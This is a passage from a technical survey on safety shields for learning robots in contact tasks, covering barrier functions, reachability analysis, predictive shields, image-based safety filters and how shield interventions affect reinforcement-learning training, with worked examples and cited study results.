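Many robots used for contact tasks control motor torque instead of velocity. If the motors push the tool with a force u, then m·v̇ = u − F. The barrier still changes at the rate ḣ = −k·v, which does not contain u. Because u affects only how fast ḣ changes, the quadratic program cannot use a constraint on ḣ to correct it.

A higher-order barrier solves this by adding a second function,

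ψ = ḣ + 10·h,

which is non-negative exactly when the tool obeys the speed limit from the velocity-controlled example. The shield then applies the barrier condition to ψ, with the same rate constant. For the 2 kg tool this gives

u ≤ F + 0.01·(15 − F) − 40·v,

with forces in newtons and v in metres per second. At 5 N and 5 mm/s, the motors may push with at most 4.9 N, slightly less than the surface pushes back, so the tool slows down.

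This version needs the tool's speed and mass as well as the force, and an error in any of them weakens the guarantee. It also covers a smaller set of states, because h and ψ must both be non-negative at the start. When the tool arrives at 0.1 m/s, h is 15 but ψ is −1,850, so the guarantee never applies. After an impact, the conditions must hold again at every level, as *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) points out for higher-order systems in general.

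*Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025) derives two second-order barriers, one that forbids contact and one that limits contact force, for example to a value from ISO/TS 15066.

### When no command satisfies the limits

The rate constant also determines how hard the robot has to brake. With the position barrier and α = 10 per second, slowing the 2 kg tool from 0.1 m/s takes 2 N of force. Raising α to 100 would let the tool make contact at 75 mm/s, ten times as fast as before, but braking would take 20 N. If the motors cannot supply this force, the quadratic program has no solution within their limits. Because 75 mm/s is also the highest safe impact speed calculated earlier, any delay in braking would cause the tool to exceed it.

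Several barriers can conflict even when the motors are strong. If a peg is wedged in a slot and each wall presses on it with 16 N, moving it left reduces the force on one side and increases it on the other, so no sideways motion can bring both forces below 15 N. Tasks that need a minimum force as well as a maximum have similar conflicts.

*Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) deals with such a pair of limits for a robot hand. Each fingertip must press hard enough to keep contact with the object without exceeding a maximum force. The filter can reduce the manipulating forces to zero if necessary, so its quadratic program always has a solution. This works where holding the object is safe, but not for the wedged peg, which is over the limit even when it stays still.

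A shield can also stall a task even when its limits don't conflict. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how the corrected robot can settle at a point that is not its goal and return there after small disturbances. In an insertion, a policy that keeps pushing the peg against the rim of the hole could end up pressing there indefinitely with almost 15 N, because the shield prevents damage but doesn't search for the hole.

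### Robust barriers and their price

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under small errors in the model or the motors, the robot still stays inside a set somewhat larger than the original safe set. For example, if the tool always moves down 1 mm/s faster than commanded, the force settles at 17 N instead of 15 N.

A robust barrier subtracts the largest expected error from the permitted speed in advance. The force then stays at or below 15 N even when that error occurs. Without the error, the tool presses no harder than 13 N, which makes this shield too conservative for a task that needs 14 N.

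*Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (Barjini, Bahari and Mattila, 2026) used such a margin in a simulation of a large industrial arm near a wall and a ceiling. It set the assumed error in joint speed to 0.0192 rad/s, which is 1.2 times the largest error measured. In the final runs the actual error stayed below this value, at 0.0154 rad/s. The proof holds only while the actual error stays below the assumed one, and a measured maximum does not rule out a larger error on a different motion or with a different load.

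The barrier came with a formal guarantee of avoiding contact, and it kept the arm from touching anything even though the commanded path led into the wall. Without the barrier, making the arm softer near obstacles reduced the peak contact force from 20.8 to 1.5 kN, but this controller had no formal guarantee.

### Polishing on a real robot

Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*, tested a force barrier during sustained contact. Their UR10e arm polished an aluminium plate, and the amount of material it removed depended on the pressure. At the edges of the plate, less of the tool touches the metal, so the permitted range of forces changes as the tool moves. The barrier is

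h = (F − F_lower)·(F_upper − F),

which is positive when the force lies between its lower and upper bounds.

In the simulation, the shield's model used a stiffness of 1,000 and a damping of 10, while the true values were 1,400 and 70. To test the shields, Kim and Sloth gave the underlying controller a target outside the permitted range. A plain barrier let the force leave the range, both in simulation and on the robot, while the robust adaptive version kept it inside.

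The robust part adds a margin for the largest possible error in stiffness and damping, and another for disturbances. The adaptive part updates the estimates of stiffness and damping during the task. A further step rules out values that don't fit recent measurements, which shrinks the margin. By Kim and Sloth's calculation, this made the shield about 48 per cent less conservative in simulation and about 30 per cent less on the robot. The proof applies only if the true stiffness, damping and disturbances lie within the bounds set at the start.

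This is good evidence that a barrier can hold a force within limits on real hardware with an imperfect contact model. But it comes from a single robot and a flat plate, and the shield switched on only after the tool had touched the plate and the force had entered the permitted range. It could not have started earlier, because the force in free air is zero, which is below the lower bound and therefore outside the safe set, so some other measure has to make the first touch gentle.

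### Learning the model behind the barrier

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of combining barriers with reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a rough model, and a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty, learns the difference between this model and the real system. The shield requires the barrier condition to hold even if the learned correction is off by k standard deviations. As data accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the shield becomes less cautious.

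At each discrete time step, the condition allows h to lose at most a fixed fraction η of its value. This accounts for sampling, provided the model predicts the next step correctly. If motor limits leave no solution, the program allows a violation but penalizes it very heavily, so that the robot stays as close to the safe set as it can.

The first test was a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The rough model overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40 per cent. With the shield, the pendulum stayed within its limits throughout training, while the same two learning algorithms without a shield violated them severely. In a simulation of cars following each other, the shielded algorithms kept the required 2 m distance in every trial. Without the shield, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training.

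Cheng and colleagues prove that the robot stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, where δ depends on k. Two standard deviations give about 95 per cent confidence at any one state, but a guarantee for a whole trial has the much stronger requirement that the estimate be good enough at every state the robot visits. The proof also assumes a valid safe set, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to compute.

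Neither test involved contact. Like SOOPER's safety proof, a Gaussian process usually assumes smooth behaviour, so data from free air would lead it to predict too confidently that the next millimetre is also free. Its uncertainty estimates near the surface would be of little use without contact data and an accurate surface position.

### Learning the barrier itself

There is no simple formula for which pushes are safe on a crowded shelf, so Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Nudge*, trained a neural network to serve as the barrier. A simulated Franka arm had to reach a target among bottles, pushing them aside where necessary but never tipping one by more than 15 degrees.

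The network takes one bottle's recent movements and the arm's next position, and outputs a number that should be positive if the bottle will stay safe. The shield runs the network for every bottle and uses the lowest number. If the proposed action fails, the shield samples nearby actions and picks the closest one that passes. Because it checks each bottle separately, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of bottles.

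Jin and colleagues trained the network on scenes with four bottles, starting with 9.6 million recorded transitions. The first version was so cautious that the arm froze in dense clutter. They then simulated the safest available action from situations near the predicted boundary and corrected the labels to match what happened. After 47 rounds, the arm could push its way through scenes with up to 40 bottles.

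With the larger of two safety margins, the arm never exceeded the 15-degree tilt limit among 4 or 10 bottles. Some runs with more bottles exceeded it, and the maximum tilt in those runs averaged 17.7 degrees with 20 bottles and 18.9 degrees with 40. When the arm moved straight to the target without a shield, the average maximum tilt in runs that exceeded the limit was between 46 and 68 degrees.

In theory, the margin must be as large as the largest error in the bottle's predicted motion multiplied by the barrier's sensitivity to that error. Jin and colleagues did not derive the margin from a bound on this error. They tried two values, and the smaller one led to more violations. The evidence for the shield is therefore experimental, much as it is for a safety critic, even though the shield has the form of a barrier function. All bottles were the same size, the gripper moved only in a plane,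 and tests on real hardware are still to come.

A learned barrier also has to indicate which of two actions is safer. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), which filters a manipulation policy using camera images, finds that the usual training signal makes this difficult. That signal comes from a classifier that labels each image as a failure or not, and its output is nearly constant except at the boundary, so the shield cannot compare actions until the last moment. In one example, a shield that intervened only at that point kept a bag from spilling but also kept the robot from lifting it. The paper proposes a margin that changes gradually as the robot approaches failure, which lets the shield make small corrections earlier.

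## How do reachability and predictive shields look ahead?

A barrier function needs a safe set in which a workable command always exists. Reachability analysis computes this set by working out where the robot's motion can lead. Predictive shields check one proposed action at a time instead of computing the whole set, and allow the action only if the robot could still get to safety afterwards.

### A game against the worst disturbance

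Hamilton-Jacobi reachability begins with a margin ℓ(s), which is positive while the robot respects its limit and negative once it has broken it. The method treats everything that follows as a game. The robot picks actions a that keep the margin high, and an imaginary opponent picks disturbances d, such as weak brakes, that push it down. The value V(s) is the lowest margin that will ever occur if both play perfectly:

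V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) },

where f gives the next state. The opponent chooses after seeing the robot's action, which makes the result cautious. If V(s) is negative, the opponent can force a violation whatever the robot does. The remaining states form the largest safe set.

Take the 2 kg tool, and count contact at more than 0.075 m/s as a violation. If the tool descends at 0.25 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², it needs

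(0.25² − 0.075²)/(2 × 1) = 28 mm

to slow down. At a height of 25 mm nothing has gone wrong yet, but V is already negative. Now let the opponent weaken the brakes by up to 0.2 m/s². The distance grows to 36 mm, so a tool at 30 mm, which was safe without the opponent, no longer is. The guarantee covers every disturbance up to the assumed bound and none beyond it.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the usual override rule. The task policy stays in control while V is positive. Once V reaches zero, the robot takes the action that leads to the highest V. In practice, designers switch at a threshold ε a little above zero to allow for delays and numerical errors.

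The reachability value function V is computed assuming the robot takes the best possible evasive action from now on, so a fast approach is acceptable as long as the robot can still brake. A safety critic instead estimates how likely a violation is if the robot keeps following a particular policy.

### Why a seven-joint arm does not fit on a grid

The exact method stores V at the points of a grid and updates the values until they stop changing. The grid for the tool has only two dimensions, height and speed. An arm with seven joints needs fourteen, an angle and a speed for each joint, and a loose object adds another twelve for its position, orientation and motion.

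| System | State variables | Values at 10 points per variable | Values at 100 points per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool above a board | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Car at fixed speed | 3 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Seven-joint arm | 14 | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁸ |
| Seven-joint arm and a loose object | 26 | 10²⁶ | 10⁵² |

With four bytes per value, even the coarse grid for the arm takes up 400 terabytes, and its points would be too far apart to be useful. If a joint turns through 300 degrees, its ten grid points are 33 degrees apart, which puts neighbouring gripper positions almost 30 cm apart at half a metre from the joint.

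### Reachable sets computed in advance

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids the grid by limiting the policy to short plans described by a few parameters, such as the speed or position to reach. A fixed controller tracks the plan the policy picks. Before the robot moves, RTS computes the region the robot could occupy under each possible plan. It widens this region by a bound on the tracking error, estimated with a detailed model of the robot.

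At run time, the shield uses the stored region to find which parameters could lead to a collision. If the policy has picked one of them, the shield samples other parameters and takes the closest safe one. Every plan ends with braking to a standstill. If the shield finds no safe plan in time, the robot finishes the previous one and stops.

The simulations in *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* included a car on an obstacle course and a drone with twelve state variables in a cluttered tunnel. Shao and colleagues report that their method earned more reward and completed more tasks than both reinforcement learning without the shield and an earlier planner that used similar reachable sets. The obstacles did not move, and safety meant avoiding all contact. A version for insertion would need to compute reachable forces as well as reachable positions, and those forces depend on surface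 properties that the designer may not know in advance.

### Learning the value function

A neural network can replace the grid. To make its training converge, Nakamura and colleagues use an existing method that mixes the current margin into every update:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s) + γ·min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

This version has no opponent, and the discount γ limits how far ahead it can detect failure. Suppose failure is certain in n steps, and the margin is +1 until then and −1 at the failure. The formula then gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.95, V is negative only in the last 13 steps, so a state 14 steps before certain failure counts as safe. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 extends the warning to 23 steps.

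Nakamura and colleagues measured how much less safe a learned controller is than an exact solution. They used a problem small enough to solve exactly, in which a simulated car had to steer around a round obstacle, and picked 250 starting states from which the exact solution always stays safe. A learned controller with access to the car's true position and dynamics kept the car safe when it started from 246 of them. That is a failure rate of 1.6 per cent, which is good for a neural network.

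### Always keeping a way out

Model predictive shielding needs a backup controller, such as full braking, and does not compute V. It also needs a set of states in which the robot can remain indefinitely without breaking a limit. The usual example of such a state is a standstill.

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts the state after this action, and then the path the robot would take under the backup controller.
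3. If the whole path respects the limits and ends in one of the states where the robot can remain, the robot carries out the action and the shield stores the new backup plan.
4. If not, the robot follows the backup plan from the last successful check.

A predictive safety filter uses MPC to search for the backup plan, and changes the proposed action as little as possible:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_policy‖² subject to all predicted states respecting the limits and the last one lying in the safe set.

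A predictive shield can approve an action even if braking alone would not keep the robot safe afterwards, for instance because the robot can still swerve. However, it has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle. Robust versions surround the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the assumed errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such predictive filters for force limits too.

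Both methods look only a second or so ahead, yet they can keep the robot safe forever by ensuring that it always has a verified backup plan. If the check at the next step succeeds, the robot gets a new plan. If the check fails or doesn't finish in time, the robot carries out the next piece of the old plan, the rest of which remains valid. So a robot with a backup plan at one step also has one at the next. A robot that starts at a safe standstill has a plan from the beginning, so by induction it always has one.

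*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to such filters, contrasts them with reward penalties, which provide no guarantees once the robot is operating. A filter does provide a guarantee, but only under certain conditions.

### How the argument fails

The backup plan is a prediction based on a model. If the tool is carrying a part that the model leaves out, the tool brakes more slowly than planned and the backup plan isn't valid. The designer has to bound such errors in advance and include the bounds in the check.

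Stopping may also be unsafe. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) ran into this problem in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated game in which a robot has to press the right button. That button can become forbidden as soon as the robot touches it, so a robot that has stopped there is already in violation. They therefore had to leave the buttons out of their shield.

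In contact tasks, an arm under impedance control can stand still while its virtual spring keeps pressing a hand against the table. The backup plan must therefore end in a state that limits force as well as speed, for example by moving the controller's target position back to the surface.

A plan must also end in a state from which the safety controller can recover. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that an earlier shield, which stores a sequence of safe moves, is safe indefinitely only if the controller can recover from every state that counts as safe. A tool 1 mm above the board and moving at 0.25 m/s has broken no limit, but the controller may be unable to recover if the plan ends there.

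A shield can also meet all its conditions and still stop the robot too often. If the shield can't verify any new action, the robot brakes and stays where it is, and the safety proof doesn't cover when it will move again.

### Braking before the tool arrives

For the 2 kg tool, a suitable backup plan is to slow from 0.25 to 0.075 m/s, continue at that speed until contact, and then stop pushing. Slowing down takes 28 mm. If the sensors and motors need 50 ms to react, the tool covers another 12.5 mm before it starts to brake. The surface may also be 5 mm higher than estimated. The shield therefore has to start braking at a height of

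28.4 + 12.5 + 5 ≈ 46 mm.

This assumes the shield checks almost continuously. If it checked only once per decision of a 10 Hz policy, the tool could travel 25 mm between checks, so braking would have to start at 71 mm.

A full stop before contact would take 49 mm, only 3 mm more, but a shield that accepts only a standstill leaves the tool hovering above the board, so the insertion never starts. The task can continue if the shield permits a gentle arrival. This requires the tool's effective mass and the surface's stiffness, in addition to the surface position needed to stop in time.

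On the stiffer surface from the earlier example (80,000 N/m), the safe speed falls to 0.0375 m/s. Braking to this speed takes only 2 mm more, and crossing the 10 mm in which the surface might lie takes 0.27 seconds instead of 0.13. If the stiffness is uncertain, assuming the higher value adds very little braking distance or time in this example.

### Stopping before a person can reach the robot

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents a shield for a robot arm that shares a table with a person. The policy chooses new target joint angles five times a second, and the shield checks the motion 250 times a second, taking about 0.5 ms per check.

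The shield encloses every part of the arm and the person in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The person's capsules grow over time because a hand may move in any direction at up to 2 m/s. The arm may take its next step only if it could still brake to a stop along its current path before any of its capsules meets one of the person's.

The joints need at least 0.2 seconds to stop from their top speed of 2 rad/s, and a person's hand can move 40 cm in that time. If the shield could check only once per policy decision, it would also have to allow for the 0.2 seconds each action lasts, and the hand could move 80 cm in total. The fast checks therefore let the robot work closer to people.

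Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with recorded human movements. About 20 per cent of trials without the shield ended in a dangerous collision, compared with none of the shielded trials. Both versions reached their goal in about 65 per cent of trials. In another 10 per cent of the shielded trials, the person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. Only the shielded policy learned to go around a person who blocked the direct route.

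The proof assumes that a tracking system locates the person within a known error, that nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, and that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Each assumption is much easier to check than a neural network's behaviour, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

Repeated emergency braking is hard on the robot and unpleasant for the person. In later simulations by Thumm and colleagues, the shield intervened in 2.5 per cent of the policy's steps. They therefore added a check before each action begins, covering the whole action and a stop after it. If this sequence might lead to a conflict, the robot instead takes a random action that passes the check or a passing action similar to the original. Interventions fell to about 0.25 per cent, with little or no loss of performance. Penalising interventions in the reward worked badly in their button game. A penalty of 0.01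 changed nothing, and a penalty of 0.1 made the policy avoid interventions however much this harmed task performance.

### Allowing contact below an energy limit

A robot that always stops before contact cannot take an object from somebody's hand. The SARA shield in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the robot keep moving when contact is possible, provided its kinetic energy is below the limit for the body part, tool shape and type of contact involved. The table also gives the speed at which a 2 kg tool reaches each limit.

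| Contact | Energy limit | Speed of a 2 kg tool |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt tool, hand | 0.49 J | 0.70 m/s |
| Edged tool, hand free to move | 0.375 J | 0.61 m/s |
| Edged tool, hand clamped | 0.02 J | 0.14 m/s |
| Blunt tool, face | 0.11 J | 0.33 m/s |
| Circuit board from the earlier example | 0.0056 J | 0.075 m/s |

The board can withstand far less than a hand can, so a shield that protects people may still let the robot break the part. At 0.25 m/s, the reduced speed that the industrial standard allows for blunt robots, the tool has 0.063 J of kinetic energy, three times the limit for an edge that traps a hand.

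For edged tools, the permitted speed depends heavily on whether the hand could be clamped, and reachability helps determine this. If the hand's reachable region doesn't touch a table, a wall or a second robot link, clamping is impossible. The shield also rules out clamping if the remaining gap is wider than the hand, or if every point on the robot link is moving away from the surface.

To measure how much shields slow the arm, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks and simulated the arm moving among them. They measured how much of its full-speed motion the arm completed in the same time. With SARA, the arm completed 92.6 per cent, or 82.3 per cent if SARA treated every contact as clamped. It completed 59.2 per cent with a shield that stopped it at the last possible moment, and 6.8 per cent with one that stopped it whenever somebody came within 1.17 m of its base. The real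 arm completed 93.7 per cent with SARA and 55.9 per cent with last-moment stopping.

They also made 100 force measurements with a device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts, and none exceeded its limit. This is stronger evidence than most shields have, because they tested the contact itself on real hardware.

The proof covers only the initial impact. A separate force sensor has to end any lasting squeeze, and doing so took up to 100 ms. The proof also assumes that the person does not move into the robot in a harmful way, but a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg, moving at the permitted 1.6 m/s, carries 0.77 J of kinetic energy, more than any of the limits in the table. The limits for sharp tools are less certain because they depend on human skin behaving like the animal dew claws used in its place.

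### Braking without leaving the path

A shield that changes the robot's path can make the policy fail. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) studied policies trained on human demonstrations. When a barrier function pushed the arm sideways to avoid a person, the arm often ended up in positions that no demonstration had covered, and the policy could not recover. The paper's own filter keeps the arm on its intended path and only slows or stops it. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs.

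A real arm sorting blocks next to a person succeeded in 80 per cent of 30 trials with this filter, compared with 43 per cent with a barrier function. Römer and colleagues also tested taking blocks from a moving hand and feeding a printed face with a fork, with energy limits of 0.014 J for a clamped hand and 0.001 J for contact near the eye. Across all the tests, success averaged 80 per cent with the filter and 79 per cent without it.

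The robot was in violation 56 per cent of the time without the filter and never with it. A violation means that harmful contact was possible if the person made the worst permitted movement. Most violations would not have led to such contact.

Performance dropped more in simulation, where converting the policy's commands into joint paths that the filter can check lowered average success from 91 to 70 per cent, before any braking. Because the robot stays on its path, a stationary obstacle in the way would stop it for good. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

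### Reachability from camera images

The methods so far work only if the designer can write the safety limit as a function of the state. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, nobody has a formula for how close the sweets are to falling out. The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues learns this from images. A world model, which is a neural network trained on recordings, compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how these numbers change with each action. A person labels images in which something has gone wrong, and a classifier trained on the labels supplies the margin ℓ. The filter then learns V from the world model's predictions, without further trials on the robot.

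In the steering test, the image-based filter kept the car safe for 240 of the 250 starting states, compared with 246 for the version that was given the car's true state. On a measure of how accurately V classified states as safe or unsafe, where 1 is perfect, the image-based version scored 0.984 and the true-state version 0.987. Most of the image-based version's shortfall on this measure therefore came from learning V rather than from using images.

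In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. Nakamura and colleagues ran each method from 50 starting positions.

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
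|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy with a penalty for toppling | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The robot toppled blocks 10 times with the filter and 14 times with the more lenient critic, but chance could explain the difference with so few trials. The critic's sensitivity to its threshold is much clearer, since halving the threshold left 35 of the 50 trials unfinished and prevented only three more failures.

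For the bag, the world model learned from 1,300 recordings on a real arm. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, and in 150 a person deliberately spilled the sweets. The filter then supervised a policy trained to lift the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a better policy that lifted the bag safely without help. When a human operator swung the bag from side to side, the filter slowed the movement but did not block it.

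A new limit normally requires retraining V. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training the filter on many possible limits, each given as an image of a situation to avoid. A user can then set a new limit at run time by supplying a new image.

*Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) reports lower violation rates than the baseline, Fast-LeWM, on two contact tasks. The rate fell from 9.90 to 1.14 per cent on Cube and from 26.09 to 15.43 per cent on PushT. Overall success on Cube also rose from 54 to 99 per cent, so part of the improvement may come from better control in general.

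### What becomes of the guarantee

When a shield uses a learned model, its guarantees apply only to the model's predictions, and the real robot may behave differently. The latent state may leave out something important, the world model may predict the wrong motion, the classifier may miss a failure, or V may be inaccurate. Nakamura and colleagues cite these possible errors as the reason their filter has no formal assurance. Even a perfect V would only ensure that the robot avoids failure as well as it can in the modeled world.

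Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter only on red Skittles bags, then tested it on others. It also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. With one of these, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. They suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar objects, while the world model predicted that they would move like the old ones. This kind of error is a problem for contact tasks because parts that look the same can differ in stiffness, friction or weight.

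Missing data can also make the filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the car's training data, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could stay safe only by turning right.

Designers can restore some caution by bringing back the opponent, for example by computing V from the worst of several predicted next states instead of their average, as Nakamura and colleagues mention. This helps if the predictions disagree where the model is wrong, but they may all show a papery bag behaving like a soft one. Proving safety would require a bound on how far the real motion can depart from the prediction, for every object the robot may meet. Thumm and Althoff could assume such a bound because a human hand has a top speed. For a bag or a jammed connector, the bound would have to come from measurements and would hold only for objects like those measured.

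## Should a shield be active while the robot is still learning?

Nakamura and colleagues added their filter to an already trained policy, while Thumm and Althoff had their shield active from the first training trial. A designer can also train with a shield and then remove it, for instance if its planning is too slow for the finished product.

If the robot will be deployed with a shield, the evidence favours training it with the same one. The shield prevents violations during training, and the policy learns to work with its corrections. Removing the shield afterwards is much riskier, because a policy can complete training without a violation and still be unsafe on its own.

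### What the learner sees when its action is changed

When a shield changes a proposed action, the reward and next state result from the action the robot executed, but the training program still has to choose which action to store with them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four options. The program can store the proposed action, the executed action, or the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward. It can also store two records, one with the executed action and one with the proposed action and the penalty.

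Suppose a peg presses on the rim of its hole with 14 N, the limit is 15 N, and the policy can either push harder or ease off. The robot loses 1 point per step, to encourage speed. Pushing harder would break the part and lose another 100 points, so the shield always replaces it with easing off. The intervention penalty is 5 points. Both value estimates start at zero and count only the reward for this one step. After the policy has proposed each action many times, the estimates end up as follows.

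| What the program stores | Value of pushing | Value of easing off | Action the policy prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −1 | −1 | Neither |
| Executed action | 0 | −1 | Pushing |
| Proposed action with penalty | −6 | −1 | Easing off |
| Both | −6 | −1 | Easing off |

If the robot stores only the action it executed, it gets no data on the action the shield blocked, a problem that Recovery RL's relabelling solves. Pushing keeps its starting value of zero, which is higher than the −1 for easing off, so the policy proposes pushing at every step. The shield blocks it each time, and the part breaks as soon as somebody switches the shield off. In a neural network, the value of pushing would drift as the network learns about similar actions, but no data would correct it.

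Storing the proposed action gives correct values for the shielded robot, for which pushing and easing off have the same result. The policy therefore learns no preference between them, even though pushing without the shield would lose 101 points. The penalty makes easing off score higher than pushing. Storing both records also lets the robot learn the value of easing off from every blocked push.

Executed actions are also poorly suited to training on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which need data from the current policy. If the policy proposes pushing nine times in ten and easing off once, and the shield replaces every push with easing off, the recorded data will contain easing off ten times as often as the policy chose it.

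### Replacing, projecting and masking

What the policy learns also depends on how the shield changes the action. Suppose the policy can command speeds of up to 100 mm/s upwards or downwards, the shield allows at most 75 mm/s downwards, and the policy proposes 90 mm/s downwards.

With replacement, the shield discards the proposed action and substitutes a safe one that need not resemble it, either a fixed fallback, such as stopping, or a random choice from the permitted speeds. With projection, the shield picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, here 75 mm/s. Barrier functions and predictive safety filters usually use projection.

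Masking keeps the policy from choosing an unsafe action. If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the program deletes the unsafe ones and scales up the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit inside the permitted range. The 90 mm/s proposal becomes 67.5 mm/s, and a proposal of 50 mm/s becomes 37.5 mm/s even though it was already safe. Their formula also requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it would limit the upward speed to 75 mm/s as well, although lifting the tool faster may be harmless.

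Projection concentrates the robot's experience at the edge of what is allowed. If the policy's proposals average 80 mm/s with a standard deviation of 10 mm/s, the shield reduces 69 per cent of them to exactly the 75 mm/s limit. In a contact task, the tool would then usually arrive with no margin for a board that is stiffer than expected. Krasowski and colleagues found that several projected actions in a row could leave the robot with very few safe actions. Small numerical errors also left some of their optimisation problems without a solution, so a projecting shield needs a fallback too.

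### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of shield on two simulated tasks, balancing an upright pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each. Three of the algorithms, soft actor-critic, TD3 and DQN, can also learn from another policy's actions. The other two were versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with a short list of discrete actions. All the shields used the same precomputed safe set, which allowed for bounded disturbances.

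No shielded run broke a limit during or after training. Without a shield, the violation rate in the final drone tests was 94 to 96 per cent for TD3, soft actor-critic and continuous PPO. But unshielded discrete PPO had a violation rate of zero in these tests and scored as well as its best shielded version.

The next table shows results from the final drone tests for shields that replaced unsafe proposed actions with random safe ones. Scores closer to zero are better, and the percentages show how often the shield intervened.

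| What the program stored | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) | −0.16 (5%) |

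Storing the executed action seriously harmed only PPO, whose policies came to rely on the shield in more than 80% of steps. For TD3 and soft actor-critic, the choice made little difference. The penalty worked best for both versions of PPO and on average across all five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it where possible.

Replacement scored better on average than projection or masking. When soft actor-critic stored its proposed actions, the projecting shield intervened in 52 per cent of steps and the replacing shield in 5 per cent. Of the three kinds of shield, masking had the best score with TD3 (−0.16) and the worst with continuous PPO (−0.43). Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or an MPC controller to build on.

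These results may not carry over to insertion. In both tasks the goal is to stay near a balanced position, which is also one of the safest, so actions that earn reward are mostly safe too. In an insertion, the robot earns reward by pressing on the part with a force close to the limit. Krasowski and colleagues expect their findings to transfer because engineers can often describe a complicated system with a simple model and a bounded disturbance. For a contact task, the bound would have to cover the jump in force when contact begins.

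Penalizing the policy for each shield intervention worked badly in Thumm and colleagues' button game. If an insertion earns 10 points and normally triggers 20 interventions, any penalty above 0.5 points per intervention makes hovering above the board more rewarding than inserting the part. The policy could avoid the penalty by proposing only speeds the shield permits, but only if its inputs let it predict those speeds. A policy that receives camera images but no force readings often cannot predict them.

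### What happens when the shield is removed

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, set out to train policies that stay safe without the shield. Their algorithm, SAILR, compares the danger of the proposed action with the danger of letting a backup policy act. The backup takes over if

Q_risk(s, a) − Q_risk(s, backup) > η,

where η is a small threshold. The difference on the left is the action's advantage, here measured in danger instead of reward.

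Suppose a proposed action has a 15 per cent risk of ending in a violation and the backup has a 2 per cent risk. With η = 0.08, SAILR switches to the backup, whereas a rule that blocks only risks above 20 per cent would allow the proposed action. If both have a 60 per cent risk, the 20 per cent rule switches to the backup, but SAILR leaves the task policy in control because the backup is no safer.

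After an intervention, the backup policy brings the real robot to safety, but the training record ends at the intervention with a penalty. Because the task policy collects no reward after a rescue, it has no incentive to rely on rescues, whereas Recovery RL's relabelling leaves that incentive in place.

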